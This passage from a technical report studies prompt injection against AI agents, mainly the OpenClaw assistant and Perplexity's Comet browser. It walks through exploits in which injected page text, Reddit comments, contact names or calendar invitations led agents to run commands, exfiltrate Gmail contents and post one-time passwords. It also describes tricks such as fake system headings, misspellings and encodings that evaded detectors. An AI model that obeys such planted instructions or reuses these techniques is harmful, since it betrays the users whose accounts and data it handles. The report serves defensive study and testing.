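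The figures are old, and the attacks were all variations on one simple request, written without regard to the defence. Attackers who adapt to wrapping succeed much more often. For the OpenClaw audit, the ranking is more useful than the percentages. The project had chosen the weakest of the three methods and had not yet applied it everywhere.

### Searching for the calls that are missing

A wrapper protects only the text that passes through it. Mint Security checked this with a method that needs no special tools. It began by searching the source code for every call to the three functions that wrap text:

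```
grep -rnE "wrapExternalContent|wrapWebContent|buildSafeExternalPrompt" src/
```

This shows where OpenClaw wraps something. The auditor then needs a separate list, based on what the product does, of the routes by which outside text can reach the model. Any route without a matching call is a gap. The comparison for version 2026.2.9 gave these results.

| Route into the prompt | Wrapped? | Detail |
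|---|---|---|
| Pages from the web fetch tool | Yes | |
| Search results from Perplexity and Brave | Yes | |
| Search results from Grok | No | Wrapped in 2026.2.12 |
| Mail and webhooks | Yes | A setting can turn it off |
| Chat channel metadata | Yes | |
| Output of shell commands | No | No call in any shell-related file |
| Skill files (add-on instructions) | No | |
| Scheduled jobs | No | OpenClaw doesn't recognise them as external |

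The Grok gap was an ordinary slip. The code for all three search providers is in one file, and the line that leaves Grok's results unwrapped is 21 lines below one that wraps results correctly. A reviewer checking whether OpenClaw wraps search results would have found correct code in that file and could have missed the gap.

Scheduled jobs had a different fault. When a session started without the user, OpenClaw used the session's name to decide whether to wrap the opening message. Names beginning with `hook:` counted as external. A scheduled job's name begins with `cron:`, so OpenClaw treated its message as internal. It would have done the same for any new kind of session until someone added its prefix.

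Mint Security's own list of routes was also incomplete, because the audit's table omits the browser. According to OpenClaw's release notes for 2026.2.12, the project began treating browser content as untrusted by default and wrapping page snapshots, lists of open tabs and console messages. An auditor can search for calls mechanically and reliably, but the list of routes depends on how well the auditor knows the product.

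### Why the shell route mattered most

Shell output was a major source of strangers' text in OpenClaw because of the way people extend the assistant. A *skill* is a text file of instructions for a task, and the project's public registry listed 6,461 of them on 14 February. Many skills need something from the internet. OpenClaw's web fetch tool would wrap what it downloads, but a skill's author can instead tell the model to run `curl`, a standard download command, which returns the content as shell output with no markers or warning.

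Mint Security's example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its skill file uses `curl` for everything, including registering, reading posts and voting, and schedules the agent to check its feed every 30 minutes. The posts come from other people's agents, and Mint Security cites a research estimate that about 2.6% of posts contain hidden injections. If the skill's author had used the web fetch tool instead of `curl`, every post would have arrived inside the wrapper.

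The shell is also where an injection can do the most harm, since the tool that fetched the post can carry out instructions in it. OpenClaw had a separate check on shell commands that was strict on paper. The default policy was to deny any command outside a short list of text utilities, which didn't include `curl`.

The code for the default mode never enforced the policy, because it was written on the assumption that commands would run in a sandbox, a container isolated from the rest of the computer. But the sandbox was off by default, so OpenClaw resolved the policy to "deny" and then ran the command on the user's own machine anyway. An auditor who read only the file with the default policy would have wrongly reported that shell commands were blocked.

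Data could still have leaked with the check turned on, because it covered only the shell tool. The file-reading tool could open a file of passwords, and the web fetch tool could send the file's contents to a stranger's address. The wrapper doesn't prevent this, because it acts on incoming content.

OpenClaw's documentation now describes different behaviour. If a user explicitly asks for the sandbox and none is running, the command fails. Otherwise commands run on the host machine, and OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes running them without approval prompts as an intentional default for a single trusted user. The policy therefore no longer contradicts the behaviour, but OpenClaw can still run commands on the host without asking for approval.

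Mint Security recommended wrapping shell output whenever the command makes a network request. That would have covered Moltbook, but it requires the program to recognise such commands from their text. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 77 security advisories about the part of OpenClaw that judges commands by their text, and found several independent ways to defeat it by rewriting a command. A skill can also save a page to a file with one command and print the file with another, which makes no network request. Wrapping all shell output would be safer, but a security warning would then appear above every file listing, and the model might come to give it less weight. Nobody seems to have measured this.

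The audit consisted of reading code. It establishes that posts reached the model without a warning, but it doesn't report a live attack in which a model obeyed instructions in a post.

### Text promoted to the trusted channel

The same kind of error appeared in new places over the following months, and one instance was already present in February. GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026), an entry in its database of security advisories, reports that OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.13 copied parts of failed connection requests into the log without cleaning them or limiting their length. Anyone who could reach the program over the network could therefore write to its log. If the user later asked a model to find out from the log why something had broken, the model would read a stranger's text as a record of the program's own behaviour. The severity is low, 3.1 out of 10, because the attack works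 only if somebody has a model read the log.

Two advisories of 9 April describe a more serious problem. OpenClaw adds its own notices to the conversation in a channel labelled `System:`, which the model is meant to trust. When a command finishes in the background, OpenClaw should report it as a lower-trust event. GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) records that one code path missed that step, so output from background processes could enter the trusted channel.

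GitLab's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026) concerns wake hooks, which let another program wake the assistant with a message. That message also went into the trusted channel. The other program had to authenticate first, but this identifies only the program that delivered the text, and a mail service with valid credentials still delivers emails written by strangers.

Version 2026.4.8 fixed both flaws, which each have a severity of 7.8. In February, shell output reached the model with no label. The April flaws were worse in one respect, because they labelled some outside text as trusted. Searching for missing calls to the wrapper might not have revealed them, since the fault was in how the program classified the text.

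### Contact names and map labels

Mint Security's table covers text that a program fetches or receives. A user can also pass on a stranger's text without seeing it. Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* examines contacts and map locations that people forward to their assistant in a chat. Imperva sells security products, so the same caution applies as with Mint Security.

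OpenClaw turned a forwarded contact into text, with the name and number between angle brackets, and put it in the user's message without marking it as untrusted. As in SQL injection, the data could contain the character that marked where it ended. An attacker could include a closing angle bracket in the contact's name, and the rest of the name would then look like something the user had typed.

The phone displays only the beginning of a long name, so the attacker hid the instruction after an ordinary name and a long run of padding. Imperva got the same result with the name field of a vCard (a standard file format for contacts) and with the label of a map location. In all three cases the model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, downloaded and ran a harmless test program from a server that Imperva controlled.

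Imperva had first hidden a similar instruction in a picture, and the model didn't follow it. The researchers think that models have seen many attacks in pictures during training and few in contact cards. The text's position may matter as much. The contact's name arrived inside the user's own message, in the style of a user's request, and Ye and colleagues found that models identify the speaker largely by style. Imperva tested one model and doesn't give the number of attempts, so its report shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

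Version 2026.4.23 moved contact names, vCard fields and location labels out of the message text into a separate, structured channel for untrusted metadata, so an attacker can no longer escape by closing a bracket. The name still reaches the model as tokens, but Imperva doesn't report repeating the attack after the change. Imperva also saw similar patterns in other assistants. No standard governs how a messaging object becomes text for a model, so each developer invents a format.

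### One decision at every call

Suwansathit and colleagues examined 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. They found throughout that trust was decided separately in each part of the program, at each place where it handled outside data. In the advisories on text reaching the prompt, the overlooked sources included Slack channel details, log headers, and the names of linked resources and directories. Developers had thought of all these as information and hadn't considered that somebody might write an instruction there.

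A shared wrapping function doesn't cure this if every developer must remember to call it. A program can reverse the default by wrapping at the single point where it assembles the prompt:

```python
def build_prompt(request, parts):
    out = [request]
    for part in parts:
        if part.origin == "operator":
            out.append(part.text)
        else:
            out.append(wrap(part.text, part.origin or "unknown"))
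    return "\n\n".join(out)
```

With this arrangement, the function wraps a new search provider's results even if the developer who adds the provider forgets about security. The Grok gap, the shell gap and the scheduled-job gap were all omissions, and the function would have covered them unless someone had labelled the text as the operator's. It would not have prevented the April flaws if the code had given background output that label. But an auditor would have much less to check, because instead of tracing every route, he could search for the places that assign the label "operator" and ask whether a stranger could have written the text.

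### What the maintainers count as a vulnerability

According to OpenClaw's security programme page, nothing is out of scope, and indirect injection through web addresses, e-mails and documents is a documented form of attack. Under the project's trust model, however, the maintainers close reports of prompt injection that doesn't bypass a policy, a login or a sandbox. The trust model assumes that each installation serves one person or a team whose members trust each other.

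By that rule, a missing wrapper around shell output is a weakness in a guardrail, not a vulnerability on its own. The maintainers' reasoning is close to David C's. They decide first who may talk to the assistant, then what it may access, and they consider the model last because they assume somebody will manipulate it. These priorities are defensible, but harder to reconcile with a default that lets the manipulated model run any command on the machine without asking.

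The rule probably also affects the statistics, because a project that closes injection-only reports will publish few advisories about injection. Suwansathit and colleagues assign only 11 of the 470 advisories, or 2.3%, to the model's context window, the text the model is processing. That figure is therefore a poor guide to how common the problem is. In *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email, ...* (2026), which draws on Reddit posts and GitHub issues about OpenClaw, injection accounts for 16.7% of the classified weaknesses, though that category is broader because it includes untrusted text in tool parameters and in displayed pages.

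Part of the maintainers' case rests on better models. In their documentation, they cite a public contest with 272,000 attacks on agents in 41 scenarios, in which the success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and also hid it from the user, so the rates are lower than they would be if harmful actions alone counted. The maintainers concede on the same page that attackers who adapt have beaten leading defences more than 80% of the time.

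Willison (2026) reports a test of OpenClaw in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to e-mail his test assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and nobody succeeded. If those attempts were independent and alike, the true success rate would very probably be below 0.05%. But the system prompt included specific rules against revealing secrets or running commands because of anything in an e-mail, and each person made only three attempts on average. The result is encouraging for e-mail handled by a strong model with a prompt written for the purpose, but the test did not cover unwrapped shell output.

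An unattended agent also encounters many more injection attempts than its user sees. An agent on Moltbook that reads 15 new posts every half hour, as in Mint Security's example, reads 720 a day. At the quoted rate of 2.6%, about 19 of them contain an injection.

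## Testing a running product: the audits of Perplexity's Comet browser

Comet is a web browser made by the search company Perplexity. An assistant in its sidebar can summarise the open page, search the user's browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would. When the user asks for a summary, Comet processes the page as an article pipeline would, but it also has access to the user's logged-in accounts.

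Mint Security searched OpenClaw's source code for missing wrappers, but Comet's code isn't public, so outsiders have to show its assistant a page and watch what it does. Two security teams did this in 2025, and both had a commercial interest. Perplexity paid the first, from the consultancy Trail of Bits, to test Comet before its launch. The second worked for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

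### From a map of the product to an attack

Trail of Bits audited Comet in April 2025 but published its account, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, only in February 2026. Before attacking anything, the team did *threat modelling*, which means working out where a system keeps what is valuable and how data moves between its parts. It divided Comet into two *trust zones*: the user's machine, which holds the browsing data and the cookies by which websites recognise a logged-in user, and Perplexity's servers, which host the chat and agent sessions.

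The assistant's tools carry data between the zones. Trail of Bits names three kinds, and their functions suggest what an attacker could do with each:

| Tool | What it carries | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching an address | Text from a website to Perplexity's servers | Delivers the injection |
| Controlling the browser | Commands from the servers to the user's machine | Opens private pages, sends data out |
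| Searching the history | Browsing records to the servers | Reveals private habits |

Mapping the tools also shows a route by which data could be stolen. This route resembles a path in taint analysis, but it runs through a whole product instead of one program. In all five exploits that the testers built, the user asked for a summary of a page that the testers controlled, and the contents of the user's Gmail account reached the testers' server.

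The simplest exploit posed as an article in several parts:

1. The user asks for a summary, and the page's text goes to Perplexity's servers. It tells the assistant to fetch three fragments and join them by opening a particular address with the fragments' text inside it.
2. The assistant has the browser open the first fragment. The testers' server redirects that request to Gmail, where the user is already logged in, so the "fragment" is the user's mail.
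3. The assistant collects the other two fragments, which are harmless.
4. It opens the joining address. The mail is now part of the address, and the testers' server reads it from there.

The written instructions only had to name the testers' own site, because the redirect led to Gmail. A filter that searched the page for references to e-mail or passwords would have found nothing suspicious in them. The request was also fairly ordinary, since real websites split long articles over several pages.

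### Four techniques and some spelling mistakes

Trail of Bits sorted what worked into four techniques. *Summarisation instructions* tell the assistant how to summarise the page, and the assistant often followed them because the user had just asked for a summary. *Fake security mechanisms* present the harmful steps as a check that the assistant must pass. *Fake system instructions* and *fake user requests* put bracketed headings around the attacker's text, so that it appears to come from the operator or the user. Most of the exploits combined two techniques:

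| Exploit | Techniques | What the page claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Fake CAPTCHA | Fake security mechanism | The assistant must copy a page's text to prove that it isn't abusing the site |
| Fragments | Summarisation instructions | The article is in three parts |
| Fragments with a threat | Summarisation instructions, fake system instructions | The same, and failure may get the assistant shut down |
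| Security validator | Fake security mechanism, fake system instructions | A new policy requires validation of pages before any summary |
| User impersonation | Fake user request, summarisation instructions | The user meant a different page, and trusts that site with personal data |

The fake CAPTCHA page said that the data would be deleted immediately and that refusing would lead to a 24-hour lockout. The validator received the user's email and replied that the content was safe, with 98% confidence. The impersonation attack needed two pages, the first to grant a permission in the user's name and the second to use it.

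The testers accidentally misspelt several words in the version with the threat, and the attack worked. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it.

Trail of Bits doesn't explain the result. It would fit the suggestion by Ye and colleagues that models resist attacks whose wording they have memorised, because a misspelt word reaches the model as different tokens. Trail of Bits also doesn't say how often it ran each version, so chance may account for some of the difference.

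Either way, the episode shows how small tests can mislead. If an injection works in a share *p* of attempts, the probability that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works in 10% of attempts has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, so a tester who stops there has learned little. More repetitions fix that problem, but they wouldn't have helped a tester who had only the correctly spelt version. He might have recorded a thousand refusals and reported that the defence held, even though a misspelt version could have broken it.

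Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says in the same account that the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". That may be true of the five exploits, but given what Brave found three months later, it's hard to believe that Perplexity had fixed the weakness behind them.

### A Reddit comment and three rounds of fixes

Brave was building an agent into its own browser and examined Comet for comparison. Chaikin and Sahib report in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet passed part of a web page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions. They demonstrated the attack with an injection in a Reddit comment, so an attacker would not need their own website. They hid the injection behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it.

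A user opened the Reddit discussion and pressed the button for a summary. The assistant then looked up the e-mail address of the user's Perplexity account and started a new login, which prompted Perplexity to e-mail a one-time password. The assistant read the password in the user's open Gmail account and posted it with the e-mail address as a reply to the original comment. The attacker needed only to read the reply to take over the account.

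Browsers normally use a rule called the *same-origin policy* to stop one website from reading another's data. Chaikin and Sahib point out that the rule didn't help here, because the assistant moved between sites with the user's own access. Blocking unknown servers wouldn't have helped either, since the stolen data left through Reddit.

Their timeline shows how hard it was to tell whether Perplexity had repaired the flaw:

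| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave reports the flaw |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges it and makes a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave retests and finds the fix incomplete |
| 11 August | Brave gives a week's notice of publication |
| 13 August | A final test suggests that the flaw is patched |
| 20 August | Brave publishes |
| After publication | Further tests show that this kind of attack still works, and Brave reports it again |

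There is little doubt about the original flaw, even though Brave benefits when a rival looks unsafe, because Perplexity accepted the report and changed the product within two days. Brave is the only source for the last entry, and Chaikin and Sahib don't describe the attack that still worked.

Their first suggested remedy was for the browser to separate the user's instructions from the page's text when it sends both to the model. Willison (2025) objected in *Agentic Browser Security* that this is not so easy, because the model still receives both in one stream of tokens. He doubted that anyone could build a browser of this kind safely.

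### Retesting with different wording

A retest that repeats the reported attack can show only that this attack no longer works. The product would pass whether its developers had fixed the cause or just made the product recognise the one comment used in the attack. To tell which, the tester has to keep the attacker's aim constant and vary everything else.

Someone testing an assistant of this kind could use a harmless aim, such as getting it to open an address on the tester's own server that nobody asked it to open:

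```python
from itertools import product

hits = {}
for framing, place, spelling in product(FRAMINGS, PLACES, SPELLINGS):
    page = build_page(framing, place, spelling)   # asks for one harmless address
    hits[framing, place, spelling] = sum(
        summarise_and_check_log(page) for _ in range(20)
    )
```

Combining Trail of Bits' four techniques as framings with three places on the page and correct or faulty spelling gives 24 pages and 480 runs. Testers check the server's log because the assistant's summary may omit other actions it took. They should look at the highest count rather than the average, since an attacker will use whichever version works best. They should also keep some of the pages hidden from the developers, or the next fix may work only on the test pages.

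*In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) describes a platform in which a language model generates injection variants and tries them on an assistant inside a live browser.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Perplexity and two universities, later measured how much testing with a fixed list of attacks can underestimate the risk. In *BrowseSafe++*, they took injections from a collection gathered mostly on real websites and tried them on seven models acting as agents. Unchanged, the injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks. When a program revised each failed injection in response to what the agent had done, for up to 64 attempts in all, the success rate rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%.

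Revising the attacks also changed which models looked safer. With the original wording, attacks succeeded on 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 2.05% against Claude Sonnet 5. After revision, they succeeded on 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and 30.66% against Sonnet 5. A buyer who compared the two by replaying known attacks would have chosen the one more vulnerable to the revised attacks.

### BrowseSafe, Perplexity's detector

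Perplexity published its response in November 2025 in *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), which describes a detector for browser agents and the defences around it. Polley is one of the authors. The developers flag every tool that can return untrusted content, including tools that read mail, calendars and files, and each use of a flagged tool triggers a scan. This avoids the new decision that OpenClaw makes at each call, although someone must still flag each tool.

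The detector reads the raw content instead of a model's summary, because the page may already have influenced the summary. It divides long pages into chunks and treats the whole page as malicious if any chunk is. The system then replaces the page with a notice telling the agent that something was blocked. The notice leaves out the details, partly so that an attacker can't learn from them.

The Hacker News' *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam* (2026) reports an experiment that supports that precaution. The security company Guardio intercepted Comet's running commentary on what it flagged as suspicious and used it to revise a fraudulent page automatically. The page deceived Comet in under four minutes.

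To train and test the detector, Zhang and colleagues built 14,719 web pages, some with an attack and some without, and set aside 3,680 for testing. Harmless pages also contained hidden fields and comments, so the detector couldn't simply treat those as signs of an attack. The main results on the test pages were these:

| Detector | Recall (share of attacks found) | Precision (share of alarms that were right) | F1 |
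|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | 84.1% | 97.8% | 0.904 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, best setting | 80.1% | 93.5% | 0.863 |
| GPT-5, best setting | 79.2% | 93.0% | 0.855 |
| PromptGuard-2, larger version | 22.1% | 98.3% | 0.360 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. BrowseSafe was also faster than Sonnet 4.5, typically taking under a second rather than 23 seconds or more. But it missed about one attack in six. When Zhang and colleagues trained it without examples of injections hidden in certain places and then tested it on those places, its F1 fell to 0.788. It showed no similar drop on new websites.

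The detector's precision would be lower on real pages than in the test, because about half of the test pages contained an attack and hardly any real pages do. The published figures imply that the detector flagged about 1.7% of harmless pages. If one page in a thousand contained an injection (an invented rate), then among 100,000 pages the detector would catch 84 of the 100 attacks and raise roughly 1,700 false alarms, so about one alarm in twenty would be correct. Splitting pages into chunks would make this worse, since each extra chunk is another chance of a false alarm.

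Figures from live use also suggest that most alarms are false. *BrowseSafe++* started with about 603,000 pages that a classifier in a deployed browser agent had flagged, and added pages that matched a list of patterns. Three language models then voted on whether each distinct page contained a working instruction to an agent, and identified 58,036 that did. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, only about a tenth of its alarms would have been right by that standard. The paper doesn't say whether the classifier was BrowseSafe.

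The first outside test of BrowseSafe came within a month. In *Red Teaming BrowseSafe*, Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa (2025) report that it classified 36% of their malicious inputs as safe. They work for Lasso, which sells competing protection. They tested the detector without an agent and counted every missed input as a successful attack, whether or not a model would have obeyed the text.

Most of the attacks that BrowseSafe missed were encoded. Underhill (2026) reports in *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* that BrowseSafe classifies text without decoding it. It missed instructions in Pig Latin, the NATO spelling alphabet and base32, but consistently caught those in hexadecimal. Underhill recommends normalising and decoding text before classifying it. This works for base32, which a program can decode reliably, but a capable model can also read many private codes that no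 one has listed for decoding.

Perplexity's newer detectors, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, are much smaller and score higher. On HTML, the text detector reaches an F1 of 0.983 and flags 1.35% of harmless pages. On the same pages in Markdown, a plain-text format that many article pipelines use, it flags 7.40% of the harmless ones. An operator with such a detector would do better to run it on the HTML, before extracting the text. The scores probably overstate its accuracy somewhat. A page entered the collection only if a classifier or a pattern had flagged it and the voting models agreed, so the test contains few injections that existing tools miss.

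Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model that can spot an injection will refuse to follow it. They showed fifteen models the same pages twice, once with a request to look for attacks and once with an ordinary task. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page when asked to look for attacks. A line in the prompt telling the model to watch for injections is therefore no substitute for a separate check that can withhold the page.

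### Other ways into Comet

BrowseSafe scans what the agent's tools return, but testers have also looked for other ways to get instructions to the agent. In October 2025, *Is Perplexity Comet Safe?* (Gispan, 2025) reported that the security company LayerX had put the instruction in a link. Comet read part of the web address as a request to the assistant, so the attack did not need a malicious page.

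Later that month, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib hid an instruction in faint blue letters on a yellow background. If a user took a screenshot and asked about it, Comet extracted the words and acted on them. Sanitising the page's text can't stop this, because the instruction is in an image. The first BrowseSafe didn't cover images, but one of the two new detectors reads only screenshots.

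In March, the security company Zenity (2026) announced that a calendar invitation could make Comet read files on the user's computer or take over a password manager. As with the flaw Brave reported, the first fix was apparently insufficient. Particle.news' *Researchers Detail Calendar-Invite Hijacks in Agentic Browsers After Comet Fix* dates Zenity's report to 22 October 2025 and the first fix to 23 January 2026, and says that the researchers bypassed that fix before further patches in February.

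Since the final fix, the agent can no longer open addresses that begin with `file://`, regardless of the prompt, according to a statement from Zenity's researchers quoted in TechRadar's *Experts say Perplexity's AI Comet browser can be hijacked*. Ordinary code enforces this block, so rewording the invitation makes no difference. The fix protects the files on the computer but leaves the mail account as exposed as before.

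In August 2026, Zenity demonstrated attacks on Comet and four other browser agents at the Black Hat security conference. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that an invitation took over a whole PC through Comet in about five seconds, and that Perplexity has since fixed the flaw. Google's Gemini in Chrome resisted the attacks best. Nobody seems to have published a retest of Trail of Bits' five exploits on a current version of Comet, so it's unclear how many still work.

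### What sanitisation could have done

Trail of Bits ends its account with five recommendations:

1. Model the threats from the first day, including the ways in which a model moves data.
2. Keep system instructions, user input and external content at separate levels of trust.
3. Test regularly with a growing library of injections, including attacks in several steps.
4. Give the agent only the permissions that its job requires.
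5. Treat what the model reads like any other untrusted input, with validation, sanitisation and monitoring.

The fifth is the only one that mentions sanitisation. The second overlaps with it, because wrapping is one attempt to draw that boundary.

The exploits give some idea of how much the fifth could achieve. They were in plain English and didn't depend on hidden text or look-alike characters, so removing hidden text and normalising characters would not have affected them. Three of the five used bracketed headings to imitate the system or the user. A sanitiser could strip those headings, but this would do some harm to legitimate pages that contain them. A spelling corrector would have stopped the exploit with the typos, which failed when the testers corrected them. The fake CAPTCHA and the plain fragments page contain very little for a sanitiser to remove, because they instruct visitors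 to open another page and pass on some text, as many legitimate websites do.

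## Removing text a reader cannot see from web pages

Attackers can hide injected text so that a site's visitors and editors don't notice it. This also makes the text easier to defend against, because a pipeline can delete invisible text without judging what it means, with little effect on the quality of the summary. However, it is difficult to determine which text readers can't see.

### How a page becomes text

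A web page arrives as HTML, in which tags mark paragraphs, headings and pictures. The page's appearance depends mostly on CSS, a separate language of rules for colour, size and position. These rules can be inside a tag, at the top of the page or in another file.

A parser turns the HTML into a tree of nodes. Some nodes are elements, some are comments, and some hold plain text. The `get_text()` call in the example pipeline goes through the tree and joins the text nodes:

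```html
<p>Bins go out on Tuesdays.</p>
<!-- a comment -->
<img src="bin.jpg" alt="an image description">
<p style="color:white">a white paragraph</p>
<p class="x7">a paragraph that a separate stylesheet hides</p>
```

The result contains all three paragraphs. It omits the comment, which is a different kind of node, and the image description, which is an attribute of a tag. The extractor does not apply the CSS, because that would require most of the code in a browser, so it cannot distinguish the white paragraph from the first one.

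In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tested this with a fake council page about bin collections. He planted six instructions in the page and asked his own system of agents about the bins.

| Where the instruction was | Visible to a visitor? | Reached the model? |
|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | No | No |
| Image description | No | No |
| Block with the style `display:none` | No | Yes |
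| White text on white | No | Yes |
| One-pixel element | No | Yes |
| Note addressed to AI assistants | Yes | Yes |

Saxton asked the question in three ways, once through an agent that could run commands and send e-mail. Each time the model answered correctly, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and obeyed none of them. Three runs on one page are too few to show how often models resist. The extraction result is much more reliable, because an extractor does the same thing every time. The last row also shows the limit of filtering hidden text, since even a perfect filter would have removed only three of the four instructions and left the note.

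According to Arcjet's *Can AI assistants actually read your documentation*, some assistants run a page's scripts, evaluate its stylesheets and strip hidden elements, but this varies a good deal between tools. An operator who uses a third-party fetching tool therefore has to test whether it removes hidden text, and Saxton's page is a good model for the test.

### How much of it there is

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) looked for injections on real websites. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 variants of known injection phrases. The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Because a news report about prompt injection can contain the same phrases as an attack, they then reviewed the matches and found that more than half were not injections.

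They were left with 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The true number is higher, since the search could not find injections in other languages or in unusual wording. Two further search services, which index machines connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387. The injections were in these places:

| Place | Injections | Would `get_text()` pass it on? |
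|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers (technical lines sent before the page) | 7,887 | No |
| Structured data for search engines | 1,996 | Usually not |
| Comments | 675 | No |
| Page metadata | 221 | Only the page title |
| Ordinary HTML elements | 4,608 | Mostly |

About 70% of the injections were in places that a browser never displays, and an ordinary extractor would have dropped nearly all of those. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues reopened the pages with the 4,608 injections in ordinary elements. They found 2,703 hidden by styling and 236 in plain view. The others had disappeared or were on pages that would not load. They class 87% of all the injections as hidden.

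That figure may be slightly too high. They counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5, the usual accessibility minimum. Contrast is

(*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05),

where *L*₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and *L*₂ that of the darker, on a scale from 0 to 1. Black on white scores 21 and white on white scores 1. A medium grey on white scores about 2.8, which is tiring to read but perfectly legible.

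Most of the injections were not designed to deceive readers. There were 8,469 designed to produce useless output, such as a string of random numbers, mainly from software that copies whole websites. A total of 4,093 prohibited the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were designed to make automated visitors reveal themselves. Only 13 were designed to extract secrets, 157 contained commands for a computer or database, and 1,521 promoted a product, a source or a person. The last three groups make up at most 11% of the total, because one injection can have several aims.

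Whether the other 89% count as harmless depends on the pipeline. A summary made of random numbers is useless, but it doesn't mislead readers. In a news digest, the promotional group is the main concern, because a reader has no reason to doubt a summary that describes a product as excellent.

The number of malicious injections on web pages is probably growing. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis of Common Crawl that found 32% more in February 2026 than in November 2025. Google did not estimate how common they are overall, so the increase could be from a very small base.

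### What hidden instructions do to a summary

Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, built 141 web pages and a second version of each with a hidden instruction. A typical instruction was to write like a pirate. They hid each instruction with one of eight methods, chosen at random. They then gave two small models, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 9B, the HTML and visible text of each page and asked for a one-paragraph summary.

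The researchers read the summaries and judged that the hidden text had changed 41 of Llama's (29%) and 22 of Gemma's (16%). They also measured how similar the paired summaries were in wording and meaning, but didn't report the similarity between two summaries of the same clean page, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference came from the attack.

Four hiding methods account for all the successes:

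| Method | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata tag | 17 | 6 |
| HTML comment | 12 | 7 |
| Fully transparent block | 10 | 9 |
| Hidden script | 2 | 0 |

An article pipeline that extracts text before calling the model would drop the metadata, the comments and the scripts. It would keep the transparent block, which succeeded 10 times against Llama and 9 times against Gemma. So extraction alone would have prevented about three quarters of the successes against Llama and somewhat more than half of those against Gemma.

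However, extracting plain text from a page removes the evidence in its HTML that a paragraph is hidden, such as the paragraph's style or its position inside a comment. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections they had found, with the pages supplied in four forms. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when given plain text, 1.1% when given HTML, and 0.2% when given the server's whole response. Small models reached 8.0% on plain text.

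Part of the gap arose because the longer forms overflowed some models' input limits, and 20.3% of the HTML runs failed outright. Excluding the failed runs, however, raises the rate for HTML only to about 1.4%. Plain text omits headers and comments, so some of the 100 injections presumably never reached the models in that form. Those that did must have worked more than 3.9% of the time.

Stripping the tags removes injections in comments and metadata, but it leaves those in invisible paragraphs looking like ordinary text. A sanitiser can prevent this by using the styling information to find and remove invisible text before it strips the tags.

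### What cleaning achieves

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured the effect of two kinds of cleaning on *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a store of passages and puts the best matches in the prompt. They made 6,200 pages in the style of social media and planted instructions in five kinds of place. One cleaner removed hidden HTML and risky attributes. The other normalised the text's Unicode characters, which matters for zero-width characters, a kind that takes up no space on the screen. The attack success rates, averaged over the queries, were these:

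| Place of the instruction | No cleaning | HTML cleaning | Unicode normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden spans of text | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% |
| Text moved off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% |
| ARIA labels (names for screen readers) | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% |

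Each cleaner worked against the kind of trick it was designed for and had almost no effect on the other. HTML cleaning also barely affected ARIA labels. Guo and Wei used DOMPurify, a library that developers normally use to block malicious scripts, and it keeps ARIA labels by default because they can't run code. A sanitiser built for browsers therefore doesn't necessarily protect a language model.

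With every defence switched on, the average attack success rate fell to 4.7%. But that set-up also made the model cite a retrieved passage for each sentence, and Guo and Wei give no rate for the two cleaners alone. Of the attacks that still worked, 49% were commands in ordinary, visible body text.

Cleaning made the system slightly slower and less accurate. Guo and Wei measured search quality by *mean reciprocal rank*, which scores each query at 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage and then averages the scores. With both cleaners on and no attack in the data, this average fell from 0.462 to 0.450, and the share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points. HTML cleaning added 31 milliseconds to a typical query of about one second.

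### A visibility filter, step by step

A sanitiser that takes styling into account has five steps: parse the page, drop the comments and metadata, compute which text is visible, delete the rest and extract what remains. In outline, with invented names for the browser's functions, it looks like this:

```python
def visible_text(url):
    page = open_in_browser(url)              # parse the HTML and apply the CSS
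    page.drop_comments_and_metadata()
    hidden = [n for n in page.text_nodes() if not shown(n)]
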